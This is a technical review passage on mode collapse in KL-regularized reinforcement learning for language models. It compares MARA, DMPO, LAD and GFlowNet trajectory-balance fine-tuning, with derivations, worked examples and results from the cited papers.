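GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reject the second premise. They argue that the usual settings define a target with little diversity, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. For any two answers, the tilted target satisfies

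log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) = log(a(x₁)/a(x₂)) + (r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β

If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is about 10⁴³ times as likely under the target. So when a learned reward model gives two good essays slightly different scores, the target assigns almost no probability to the lower-scoring one. No choice of divergence would help, because a policy that matched this target exactly would still have collapsed.

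If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two answers keep their base-model ratio at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues call this a second source of collapse, because a correct answer that is rare under the base model stays rare relative to the common ones. Kruszewski and colleagues chose the filtered target for this property. The two groups agree on the mathematics but judge diversity differently, since Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the base model's variety while GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to have similar probabilities.

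A narrow target explains little of why GRPO lost problems in Lean. Even if the target had only one correct proof per problem, a model that matched it would solve every problem and have perfect coverage. GRPO must therefore have lost problems because it failed to match the target. With exact gradients and a separate table of scores for each problem, training on a yes/no reward would never lower the success rate on any problem, so the likely causes of this failure are gradient noise and the parameters that all problems share.

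GX-Chen and colleagues also question how much the fourth premise applies to language models. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks settles on one peak with the reverse KL and spreads over both with the forward KL. A table with an adjustable score for each value can reproduce both peaks with either divergence, and GX-Chen and colleagues expect large language models to behave more like the table. Go and colleagues' film-review test supports this view, since the reverse-KL policy regained its entropy once it could match the target. However, networks trained on thousands of problems may not be so flexible.

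Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target through the reward. Among the sampled answers whose reward is above a threshold, MARA chooses the one with the highest base-model probability as an anchor z. Each answer x above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · log(a(z)/a(x))

The extra reward cancels the differences in base-model probability. In the four-answer example with β = 0.25, the anchor is B. The rewards become 1 for B, 1.17 for C and 1.45 for D, and the target gives B, C and D 33% each and A 1%.

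A uniform target can cause its own problems when the answers are long texts, because base-model probability no longer favors clear answers over strange ones that also pass the threshold. A correct proof padded with irrelevant steps would have the same weight as the original, and there are far more ways to pad a proof than to write a clean one.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to generate 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one run across the values of β and random seeds collapsed to a single answer. Many runs with MARA produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

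This supports MARA, but it is poor evidence that the original target caused the collapse. The rewards were equal, so the tilted target kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most of the collapsed runs collapsed to 1, the likelier answer under the base model, but the others collapsed to 2. Noise amplified by training can explain a collapse to the less likely answer, which the target cannot.

MARA's advantage was smaller on tasks where the reward is not a simple yes or no. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The base model gave 4.0 distinct answers on average, and RLOO lowered this to 3.9. MARA raised it to 4.1 with a reverse-KL penalty and 4.6 with a forward-KL penalty. MARA's answers also scored higher than RLOO's on a reward model not used in training. Every trained version scored lower than the base model on a second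 measure of diversity, based on differences in meaning.

### Adding a matching term to GRPO

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also attribute collapse to the reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, but their argument weakens the premise that the target is sound. They treat GRPO as the limit where the temperature, which plays the role of β, goes to zero. If one answer has the highest reward, the target in this limit puts all its probability on that answer. The forward KL to the same target would also favor complete collapse, so the choice of divergence cannot be the only problem.

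Their method, DMPO, uses a positive temperature τ and adds a matching term to GRPO's loss. For a group of sampled answers, it computes two sets of shares:

- Target shares are proportional to exp(r/τ).
- Policy shares are proportional to exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token.

The added loss is the average squared difference between the two. Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation to the forward KL. They use squared error because the forward KL's gradient can become very large.

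Averaging log-probabilities over tokens loosens the match, because the policy shares barely reflect large differences in probability. If two equally good answers are both 400 tokens long and one is a thousand times as likely as the other, their policy shares are still 0.504 and 0.496. When rewards differ, the averaging means that even a small reward difference requires a very large difference in probability. At τ = 1, matching a reward difference of 0.1 requires an average log-probability difference of 0.1 per token, which makes the better of two 400-token answers e⁴⁰ times as likely as the other. The matching term also has no effect on answers outside the sampled group.

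Li and colleagues tested DMPO mainly on NP-hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Their quality ratio compares a solution's value with that of a conventional solver's solution and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization problems in text, quality ratio | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Optimization problems with images, quality ratio | 38.4% | 43.1% |
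| Six math benchmarks, average accuracy | 42.5% | 44.5% |

These are improvements in quality, but none of the three tests measures coverage. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, whereas broader coverage would normally raise entropy. Li and colleagues interpret this as confident reasoning that still keeps several strategies available.

When the researchers trained with only the matching term, the quality ratio on the image problems was 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's. They conclude that the improvement comes from combining the matching term with reward maximization. However, their ablation table lists a quality ratio of 43.9% and a success rate of 83.3% for the full method, while the main results for the same benchmark list 43.1% and 61.9%. This discrepancy makes the contribution of each part hard to judge. DMPO offers little support for the claim that switching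 from the reverse to the forward KL preserves diversity, because its matching term is a different objective and works best alongside ordinary reward maximization.

### Learning advantage distributions

*LAD* (Learning Advantage Distributions) replaces GRPO's objective entirely. Its target is proportional to

π_old(x) · exp(A(x)/η)

where π_old is the policy that generated the current samples, A(x) is the answer's advantage over the average, and η controls how strongly the advantage counts. This is also the optimal policy for a reinforcement-learning step that limits how far the policy can move from π_old. LAD therefore keeps the target of such a step and changes the divergence, which makes it a more direct test of the dispute than DMPO.

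The loss avoids computing normalizing constants. For each sample, it divides π/π_old by exp(A/η), applies the function f of an f-divergence, and multiplies the result by exp(A/η). As long as f is strictly convex, the minimum is still the normalized target. Once a good answer's probability has risen far enough, the gradient stops increasing it.

Unlike the filtered target, LAD's target changes during training. If π_old is the collapsed policy and all correct answers have the same advantage, the next target keeps B, C and D in the proportions 90 to 7 to 1. LAD may slow the loss of C and D, but it cannot restore the base model's proportions because it has no record of them.

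In the main math experiment, LAD was used with the Jensen–Shannon divergence to train Qwen2.5-7B. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 40.1%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO and 38.5% for the best alternative. Its average pass@32 was 65.8%, 2.6 points above FlowRL, a GFlowNet-based method. In code, LAD's average score on LiveCodeBench was 33.5%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO, and its pass@16 was 52.0%, compared with 51.3%. On problems from the AIME math competition, a GPT-4 judge rated the variety of LAD's solutions at 2.58, compared with 2.04 for GRPO. The main comparisons are with other trained models, so they do not show whether the LAD model could still solve every problem that its base model could. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters.

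LAD also compared six divergences on math. Total variation, Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon did better on average than the forward KL, the reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two KLs. LAD attributes this to the symmetry of the better three, but Jeffreys divergence is symmetric too. A more consistent explanation is that only the better three have an upper limit. This agrees with Go and colleagues' GPT-2 results, in which Jensen–Shannon gave the best balance. Both sets of results suggest that replacing the reverse KL can help, but they do not favor the forward KL as its replacement.

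A smaller experiment tests whether collapse comes from a network's inability to match the target. The policy chose among 50 options and had a separate adjustable value for each, so it could represent any distribution over them. The target had three peaks. GRPO had a KL penalty that gave it the same theoretical optimum as LAD, and both methods ran for 4,000 steps with 32 samples per step. LAD recovered all three peaks, while GRPO put nearly all its probability on one option.

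GRPO's collapse here must come from the path or the noise of training, since neither a narrow target nor a restricted policy can explain it. The same is true of the collapse that Dymetman found in a policy able to represent its target. To separate the effects of training from those of a limited network in Lean, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest, as future work, starting at a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more coverage than one trained at a high α from the start, the path would be responsible. If it lost just as much, the more likely cause would be the network's limited ability to represent the target at that α.

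## GFlowNet fine-tuning and sampling from a posterior

If a policy has almost stopped producing an answer, that answer is hard to recover by training on the policy's own samples. DPG can train on samples from another model, but its importance weights can be very noisy. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a sampler that learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a given weight. It can train on text from almost any source without importance weights. Hu and colleagues used GFlowNet training for targets that need no separate reward function, because the base model supplies the weight for each text.

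### Posterior targets

Let X be a question, Y its answer, and H a hidden text between them, such as the reasoning that leads from one to the other. (Hu and colleagues call the hidden text Z, a letter that also stands for the normalizing constant.) The base model gives the whole sequence a probability a(XHY). The posterior target makes each hidden text as likely as this joint probability warrants:

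p(H | X, Y) = a(XHY) / Σ a(XH′Y), summed over all possible hidden texts H′

X is the same for every H, so we can divide out its probability and give each H the weight a(H|X) · a(Y|XH). The first factor is the probability that the model writes H after the question, and the second is the probability that it then writes the answer. Normalizing these weights gives the tilted target with reward log a(Y|XH) and β = 1. The normalizing constant is a(Y|X), the model's probability of writing Y after X, summed over all hidden texts H.

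In the four-answer example, let A, B, C and D now be lines of reasoning with the same base probabilities. Suppose the model writes the correct answer 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after each of the others. The weights are then 0.05, 0.27, 0.135 and 0.045. Dividing them by their sum, 0.5, gives posterior probabilities of 0.10 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.09 for D.

Infilling has the same form, with X as the beginning of a story, Y as the end, and H as the missing middle. A model that continues from X alone may write a middle that doesn't fit the ending. In chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, H is the chain of steps.

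Tempered continuation has no Y. The target weight of a continuation is a(H|X)^(1/T), where a temperature T below 1 favors continuations that are already likely under the base model. This is again a tilted target, with log a(H|X) as the reward and β = T/(1 − T). Ordinary low-temperature sampling gives a different result because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately. In the original four-answer example, A and D open with "Suppose" and B and C with "Let". At T = 0.5, the target gives A a probability of 0.68 and B 0.25, while sharpening one word at a time gives them 0.59 and 0.32. Hu and colleagues used a tempered target in their sentence-continuation test.

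The policy receives both X and Y for infilling, but only X for reasoning, because the answer to a new question is unknown. After training, the policy writes several lines of reasoning for a new question, the base model completes each with an answer, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

### The trajectory-balance loss

Researchers first used GFlowNets to design objects such as molecules, which a sampler can assemble piece by piece in many orders. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loss that compares the probability of a complete sequence of steps with the weight of the object it produces. A language model writing from left to right can produce a given text in only one way, so the loss has a simple form.

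We want the policy's probabilities to be proportional to the target weights, so that Z · π(x) = P(x) for every text x. Taking logarithms and squaring the difference between the two sides gives the trajectory-balance loss:

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log P(x))²

Z is not known in advance, so training adjusts an estimate of it, in log form, along with the policy. If the loss is zero for every text, then Z · π(x) = P(x) for every text x, where Z is the estimate. The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so summing both sides over all texts gives Z = ΣP(x). The estimate therefore equals the true normalizing constant, and the policy equals the target.

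When the model being trained still equals the base model and Z has its correct value of 0.5, the difference inside the square is log 5 ≈ 1.61 for line of reasoning A and log(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.59 for each of B, C and D. A training step therefore lowers the log-probability of A and raises that of the other three.

Every weight must be positive because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a filtered target has to give failing texts a small positive weight. A low average loss is a weaker guarantee than a loss of zero. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) discusses bounds on the KL divergence from the target, but they depend on the largest error for any complete sequence, which makes them impractical for measuring how close a trained model is to the target.

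### Comparing a text with its own beginnings

The trajectory-balance loss gives one error for the whole text and does not indicate which part of the text caused it. Subtrajectory balance applies the same condition to parts of a text. Let F(s) be the total target weight of all texts that begin with the prefix s. The policy matches the target if, for any prefix s and any longer prefix s′ that continues it,

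F(s) · π(the tokens added | s) = F(s′)

For the tilted target, F(s) is a(s) · ψ(s), where ψ(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s. At the empty prefix, F equals Z. Computing F exactly is as hard as computing ψ, so most versions of the method train a network to estimate F.

Hu and colleagues avoided this extra network. In their tasks the hidden text may end after any token, so every prefix s is also a possible complete text with its own weight R(s). When the policy matches the target, R(s) = F(s) · π(stop | s), which lets us replace F(s) with R(s)/π(stop | s). The loss for a text of n tokens is then a sum over all pairs of its prefixes, including the empty one and the full text. For a shorter prefix s and a longer one s′, the term is

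( log [ R(s) · π(the tokens added | s) · π(stop | s′) / (R(s′) · π(stop | s)) ] )²

This version checks whether the probabilities of two complete texts, one of which is the beginning of the other, have the same ratio as their weights. If stopping after three tokens gives a weight of 0.02 and stopping after five gives 0.06, the policy should be three times as likely to write the longer text. Z cancels from the ratio, so this version does not need an estimate of it. Every text begins with the empty text, so if the ratios match for all such pairs, all the probabilities are in the right proportions.

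A text of five tokens provides 15 comparisons. These comparisons require the weight of every prefix, which for a posterior target means computing the probability of Y after each one. Hu and colleagues used short hidden texts, of at most 25 tokens in the story experiment and five in the subjectivity experiment.

The same loss had appeared in reinforcement learning several years earlier. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that maximize reward plus τ times their entropy. They proved that for the best such policy, along any sequence of actions,

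V(start) − V(end) = the sum of (reward − τ · log π(action)) over the steps

when future rewards are not discounted. V is the value of a state, or the best result obtainable from it. The converse also holds: a policy and value function that satisfy the equation everywhere are optimal. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) proves that this loss equals the subtrajectory loss times the square of the temperature. For text, the value of a prefix is τ · log F.

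### With the policy's own samples, the gradient is that of the reverse KL

Suppose every training text comes from the current policy. We differentiate the loss while holding the samples fixed, as standard software does, and average the result:

E[∇L(x)] = 2 · E[(log Z + log π(x) − log P(x)) ∇ log π(x)], with x sampled from π

The average of ∇ log π(x) over the policy's samples is zero, so adding a constant inside the parentheses does not change the expected gradient. We can therefore use the true value of log Z even if the current estimate is wrong, and the parentheses become log(π(x)/p(x)). The result is

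E[∇L(x)] = 2 · E[log(π(x)/p(x)) ∇ log π(x)] = 2 · ∇KL(π||p)

The last step is the f-divergence formula for the reverse KL. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) proved the result for GFlowNets in general in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, when the rule for tracing an object's construction backward is fixed. Text needs no such rule because each prefix has only one predecessor.

The squared log-ratio gives the right gradient for the reverse KL, but its average is not the reverse KL. The K3 estimator averages to the reverse KL but gives the wrong gradient.

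For a tilted target, the match with KL-penalized reinforcement learning is even closer. The penalized reward is r(x) − β · log(π(x)/a(x)), which equals β · (log P(x) − log π(x)). If we subtract β · log Z as a baseline, the REINFORCE step for a sampled text is β/2 times the trajectory-balance step, so the two updates differ only in step size.

The estimate of log Z therefore acts as a baseline. Whitammer and colleagues showed that training it by gradient descent is the same as keeping a running average of log P(x) − log π(x), if the learning rate is set accordingly. When the policy is near the target, log(π(x)/p(x)) is close to zero for every text, so the updates contain little noise. *Trajectory balance* compares this with a REINFORCE estimator that keeps an additional ∇ log π(x) term, which averages to zero but remains noisy after the policy has learned the target. Reinforcement learning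 with a good baseline does not have this problem.

GFlowNet training on the policy's own samples therefore has the known weaknesses of the reverse KL, including a tendency to lose entropy early in training. Any advantage over KL-penalized reinforcement learning must come from less noisy estimates or from training on samples from other sources.

Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, similarly proved that relative trajectory balance, a version of the loss for tilted targets, is proportional to the loss of Trust-PCL, a variant of path consistency learning with a KL penalty. Earlier research had reported that relative trajectory balance solved a simple problem, turning an even mixture of 25 bell curves in the plane into an uneven one, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed some of the peaks. Deleu and colleagues traced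 this failure to the reward, which made the optimal policy differ from the intended target. With a corrected reward and importance sampling to reweight samples from other policies, REINFORCE matched the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance.

Similarly, the random-integer experiment of Hu and colleagues compares two targets more than two algorithms. A reward-tilted target keeps the base model's skew when all valid integers get equal rewards, whereas the GFlowNet loss targeted the uniform distribution. A KL penalty combined with a reward of −β · log a(x) for each valid integer would also have targeted the uniform distribution, because the reward contributes a factor of 1/a(x), which cancels a(x).

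The GFlowNet model matched its uniform target almost perfectly. In a sample of 512,000 integers from the trained model, the KL divergence was 0.0000975. A perfectly uniform sampler would show about 0.000098 by chance in a sample of that size.

### Training on texts from other sources

If the network can represent the target, the trajectory-balance loss can reach zero for all texts at once. The minimum is then the same whatever distribution the training texts come from, as long as every text has some chance of appearing (full support). Off-policy training, which uses texts that do not come from the current policy, therefore needs no importance weights. If the network cannot represent the target, the source of the texts does matter, because the network will fit the texts it sees most often at the expense of others. Off-policy training also makes the estimate of log Z more important, because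 errors in it no longer average out.

Hu and colleagues built each training batch from three sources:

- the current policy
- a tempered version of the policy, with a temperature between 0.5 and 2
- a replay buffer, which stores texts from earlier in training

A temperature above 1 flattens the policy's distribution and makes rare texts more common. Take the nearly collapsed policy from earlier, with A at 0.02, B at 0.90, C at 0.07 and D at 0.01. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 2 raises D's share of the samples from 1% to about 7%. A replay buffer can raise it much more. Suppose D's probability under the policy has fallen to one in a million, so the policy will hardly ever produce it, while the posterior gives it 0.09. If half of each batch comes from a buffer in which D is one of four texts, D makes up at least an eighth of the training data, and its expected contribution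 to the gradient is about 125,000 times as large as with the policy's samples alone. The update for each copy of D stays moderate because the loss multiplies its gradient by twice the log of the ratio between D's posterior and policy probabilities (log 90,000 ≈ 11), instead of by the ratio itself.

Someone or something must first find D. Before training started, Hu and colleagues filled the buffer with candidate texts. In the subjectivity experiment, the buffer then kept the highest-weighted texts and dropped others as higher-weighted ones arrived. Unlike such a buffer, the policy's own samples have full support.

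Whitammer and colleagues measured the benefit of off-policy training on a problem where they could compute the target exactly. The task was to infer from 100 observations which variables in a small network depend directly on which others. The target was the posterior over all possible graphs, about 29,000 for five variables. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (at most 0.69) from this posterior.

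| Training | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, policy's own samples | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, policy's own samples | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, other samples with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |
| Trajectory balance, other samples | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |

With the policy's own samples, the two losses performed about equally well, as the theory predicts. Off-policy samples made trajectory balance almost exact but made the reverse KL much worse on the two larger problems, where the importance weights were too noisy. These graphs are tiny compared with the space of possible texts, so the size of the gap may differ for language models.

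Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, tested off-policy training on language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Large training systems often generate answers on some machines while updating the model on others, so the answers come from an older version of the model. Fawkes and Hartford set this delay to 50 training steps and trained on math problems from GSM8K and MATH. Standard GRPO did not work with this delay, and a version of PPO with several corrections for old data gave inconsistent results across models. Their own losses needed no clipping or importance weights.

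They also extended the squared loss to other f-divergences. If δ is log(π(x)/p(x)), the loss for the reverse KL is δ²/2, and the loss for the forward KL is exp(−δ) + δ − 1. When the samples come from the policy, the average gradient of each loss equals the gradient of its divergence. Each loss still has its minimum at the target when the samples come from elsewhere. Losses closer to the forward KL gave policies with more entropy, as expected.

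The language-model experiments multiplied δ by β before computing the loss, to prevent very large values. This only rescales the squared loss, but it changes which divergence each of the other losses corresponds to. The multiplier for the forward KL becomes 1 − (p(x)/π(x))^β, which is the multiplier for the α-divergence with α = 1 − β. For small β, the loss labeled forward KL therefore corresponds to an α-divergence near the reverse KL.

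Fawkes and Hartford point out that the large language models Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 were also trained with a form of the squared loss. This form uses the policy that generated the samples as the reference distribution instead of the original base model, so the target changes during training, as in LAD.

### Filling in a missing sentence

Hu and colleagues tested infilling on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories. Given the first three sentences and the last, the model had to write the fourth. No pretrained model they tried gave plausible stories a high probability, so they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the whole training set and used the result as the base model. They then trained the policy on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. They compared it with prompting the base model and with supervised fine-tuning on the same 900 stories.

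| Method | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | GLEU-4 | Coherence, rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The first three measures compare the generated sentence with the original, and the last is a rating from 1 to 5. The original stories scored 4.3 for coherence. GFlowNet fine-tuning did best on every measure, although the differences in BLEU and GLEU are small compared with the spread between runs.

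The published samples suggest that part of the GFlowNet model's advantage comes from stopping after one complete sentence. In one story, a man's beer bottle bursts in the freezer and he ends up drinking a warm beer. The GFlowNet model mostly suggested single complete sentences, such as "He tried to clean up the freezer." The other two models often began a second sentence and broke off in the middle. The GPT-4 judge's instructions also included an example of a story that deserves the lowest score, in which the filled-in sentence consists of two fragments that appear among the supervised model's samples. This may have led GPT-4 to rate the supervised model's other unfinished sentences more harshly. A supervised model that stopped after one sentence would be a fairer comparison.

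During training, the researchers lowered a temperature on the weights from 1.1 to 0.85, so the final target was somewhat sharper than the posterior. Starting with a flatter target makes early exploration easier, much like starting with a larger β and gradually lowering it.

### Learning to explain a label

The second experiment used SUBJ, a set of sentences about films labeled as objective or subjective. The base model was the instruction-tuned GPT-J from the random-integer experiment. Without examples, it labeled only 51.7% of the sentences correctly, hardly better than guessing. In the template "This review is [H], so it is [Y]", H is a phrase of up to five tokens and Y is the label. For each test item, the trained policy generated ten phrases, the base model assigned a label after each, and the majority label became the prediction.

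The table gives accuracy after training on 10, 20 or 50 labeled examples, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 61.3% | 61.8% | 65.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3% | 69.1% | 89.7% |
| GFlowNet | 71.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| GFlowNet, buffer not filled in advance | 64.7% | 68.7% | 77.0% |
| Same, with one phrase per test item | 63.9% | 65.9% | 75.4% |
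| GFlowNet, then supervised | 75.2% | 78.7% | 89.9% |

GFlowNet fine-tuning beat supervised fine-tuning by 7 points with 10 examples and by 12 with 20, but was slightly behind with 50. The buffer initially held phrases obtained by prompting the base model in reverse. Without them, GFlowNet fine-tuning was no better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 or 20 examples and much worse with 50. Its advantage therefore depended on good off-policy data, as we would expect from the reverse-KL equivalence. The same was true in the arithmetic test.

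Higher accuracy does not mean that the phrases are good explanations. With 50 training examples, the policy's most common phrases for objective items included "about a factual event" and "based on facts". For subjective items, the most common was "about a movie review", which also made up 7% of the phrases for objective ones. The posterior assigns high probability to any phrase that is likely after X and makes the correct label likely, even if it doesn't explain the label.

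### The expectation-maximization step

The last row of the table adds a second stage, in which training also improves the model that turns the hidden text into an answer. The goal is to raise a(Y|X), the total probability of the correct answer, which is a sum over every possible hidden text. Its gradient has a convenient form:

∇ log a(Y|X) = E[∇ log a(HY|X)], with H sampled from the posterior p(H | X, Y)

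When we differentiate the logarithm of Σ a(HY|X), each term contributes ∇a(HY|X) divided by the sum, which equals the term's posterior probability times ∇ log a(HY|X). So if we can sample from the posterior, we can improve the model by ordinary supervised training on the samples.

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between an expectation step, which uses the GFlowNet policy to sample hidden texts from the posterior, and a maximization step, which trains the model to make those texts and their answers more likely. In the example, the base model reaches the correct answer 50% of the time. If a maximization step changed only how often the model chooses each line of reasoning, and matched the posterior exactly, the probability of A would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 and the model would reach the correct answer 82% of the time. After another round, this would rise to about 89%. B,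 C and D would keep their relative proportions throughout, since the correct answer is equally likely after each of them.

Each round of EM changes the model and therefore the next posterior, so EM as a whole has no fixed target. Hu and colleagues ran one round. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points with 10 examples and 2.2 points with 50, but fell by 2.4 points with 20. With three runs per setting, this is weak evidence that the extra step helps.

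All of Hu and colleagues' experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added parameters. They expected the results to hold for larger models but did not test any. They also note that better sampling cannot correct the base model's errors, since the base model supplies the weights.

### Searching for prompts

The hidden text can also be an instruction. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, used GFlowNet training to search for prompts that make a language model perform better on a task. One model writes candidate prompts, and a second, the target model, tries each prompt on a small set of training examples. The weight of a prompt is

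(number of training examples answered correctly + a small constant) × (probability of the prompt under a reference model)

A true posterior would use the probability of all the correct answers given the prompt. Cho and colleagues found that this probability was only weakly related to accuracy on test questions, so they used the number of correct answers instead. This count favors accurate prompts much less strongly. A prompt with 16 correct answers has only about twice the weight of an equally plausible prompt with eight, while the reference model's probabilities for two instructions can easily differ by a factor of thousands. The target therefore depends mostly on how natural a prompt sounds. This matters less here because the method keeps the best prompts it finds during the search and doesn't need typical samples to be good.

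Off-policy training suits the problem because testing a prompt takes a lot of compute. The method stores each prompt with its number of correct answers and trains on it again later, mixing stored prompts with new ones sampled from a tempered policy. The loss is trajectory balance with log Z estimated from each batch, because a learned value proved unstable.

At each step, a second component adds two random prompts from the buffer and one of the best so far to the instructions given to the prompt-writing model and the reference model. This directs the search toward promising prompts but also changes the reference probabilities, so the target distribution changes during training.

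On six text-classification tasks, the resulting prompts averaged 78.7% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative. On 24 tasks that required working out a rule from examples, they averaged 65.0%, compared with 57.7%. The gain was much smaller on GSM8K (94.2% compared with 93.5%), and the method scored slightly below the best alternative on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The models that wrote and used the prompts had 2 to 11 billion parameters.

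Cho and colleagues also tested the two components separately on ten text-generation tasks.

| Training data | Fixed instructions | Instructions updated with earlier prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own samples | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Replay buffer included | 75.2% | 80.2% |

Training on stored prompts added 0.8 points with fixed instructions and 2.2 points with updated ones. Updating the instructions added 3.6 to 5 points, so more of the improvement came from showing the model earlier prompts than from training on them again.

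## Estimating the normalizing constant at scale

Computing the trajectory-balance loss requires a value for log Z. The biography model had no prompts, so it had a single Z, and DPG could keep improving the estimate throughout training. A model that answers questions has a different Z for every question.

### A separate constant for each prompt

For a yes/no reward, the tilted target for a prompt x has

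Z(x) = 1 + s · (exp(1/β) − 1)

where s is the base model's pass rate on that prompt. With β = 0.5, Z is 4.19 in the four-answer example and 1.06 for a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, log Z is 9.3 for the first problem and 5.4 for the second.

If the estimate of log Z is too high by c, the gradient for every sampled answer y has an extra term, 2c · ∇ log π(y|x). This term makes training lower the answer's log-probability more than it should, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the estimate is too low, the extra term pushes the log-probability of every sampled answer up instead.

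When answers are sampled from the current policy, an error in the estimate of log Z only adds noise. In the four-answer example, the correct value of log Z is 1.43. With that value, the number that multiplies the gradient (before the factor of 2) has a mean square of 1.19 at the start of training. With an estimate of 5, the mean square is 17.

An error in log Z also biases the update when the answers come from a source other than the current policy. Suppose the policy already matches the tilted target, but training uses a replay buffer in which A, B, C and D are equally common. If log Z is too high, training lowers the probability of D, because the buffer contains D more often than the policy produces it, and raises the probability of B. If log Z is too low, training pulls the policy toward the buffer's proportions. If log Z is learned during training, the error will eventually be corrected,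 but until then it pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

### Averaging weights and averaging their logarithms

DPG estimates Z with a running average of importance weights. With thousands of prompts, each prompt's average gets little data. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 17,400 math problems for up to 300 steps with batches of 512, so each problem came up at most about nine times on average.

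An estimate from only a few answers may also be very poor. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and we sample 16 answers from a base model with a 1% pass rate on a problem. The true value of log Z is 5.4. In 85% of cases all 16 answers are wrong and the estimate is 0. If one answer is correct, the estimate is 7.2.

The alternative is to average the logarithms of the weights over the K answers sampled for a prompt:

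estimate of log Z(x) = average of [log a(y|x) + r(y)/β − log π(y|x)]

This is a biased estimate of log Z. Since P = Z · p, each log-weight equals log Z − log(π/p), and the average of log(π/p) over the policy's answers is the reverse KL. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

log Z − KL(π||p)

In the four-answer example with π equal to the base model, the log-weight is 0 for A and 2 for each correct answer. The average log-weight under the base model is 1.00, while the log of the normalizing constant is 1.43. The difference of 0.43 is KL(a||p).

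This error is the same for every answer to a prompt, so with samples from the current policy it acts only as a baseline. (Each answer also contributes to its own baseline, which multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K.) The average log-weight is a better baseline than the true log Z. For the problem with the 1% pass rate, the average is 0.1. Using the true value, 5.4, instead would make the mean square of the gradient multiplier about 29 times as large. The difference between the two values shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the target, because the KL goes to zero.

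When the group's average log-weight replaces log Z, the loss is the variance of the log-weights within the group. This variance is zero when all the log-weights are equal, so training doesn't change a policy that already matches the target, even if the answers come from a replay buffer. With a fixed wrong value of log Z, training on those answers can move the policy away from the target.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kimi K1.5 approximates the normalizing constant with the average reward. This is the same formula with log a − log π equal to zero, because Kimi's reference model is the policy that generated the answers.

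### Early uses of the batch average

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flow of Reasoning*, trained models to solve puzzles in several different ways. They considered log Z too difficult to learn in a language model and used the average log-weight of a mini-batch instead. Liu and colleagues describe this method as using one value of Z for all prompts. The loss that Yu and colleagues present contains no such value, but the average does amount to a shared value if a mini-batch mixes several problems. At β = 0.1, a single value for all prompts would be wrong by about 2 for at least one of the two problems above.

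In this method, the policy chooses whole reasoning steps, such as moving a block, instead of tokens. Different sequences of moves can produce the same arrangement of blocks, so the loss has an extra term for tracing a solution backward, with all possible previous arrangements equally likely. The target weight is 100 for reaching the goal, plus a smaller reward for steps that are likely under the language model.

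Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 15 block-stacking puzzles that required six moves. With 40 tries per test puzzle, the model solved 78% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 25% after PPO and 41% after the token-level GFlowNet method of Hu and colleagues. Without local search, which rebuilds the end of the best solution in each batch, the figure fell to 54%. Removing the replay buffer instead lowered the figure to 72%. These results show that finding good solutions to train on helps, but they do not compare ways of estimating Z.

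*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025) computes the average separately for each prompt. Some processors continuously generate answers and store them in a replay buffer, while another trains the policy on answers from the buffer. The average log-weight is noisy when K is small. In the four-answer example, its standard error is 0.5, and it would fall to 0.22 with 20 answers. Bartoldson and colleagues used about 20 answers per prompt to reduce the noise in the gradient, while similar methods use 4.

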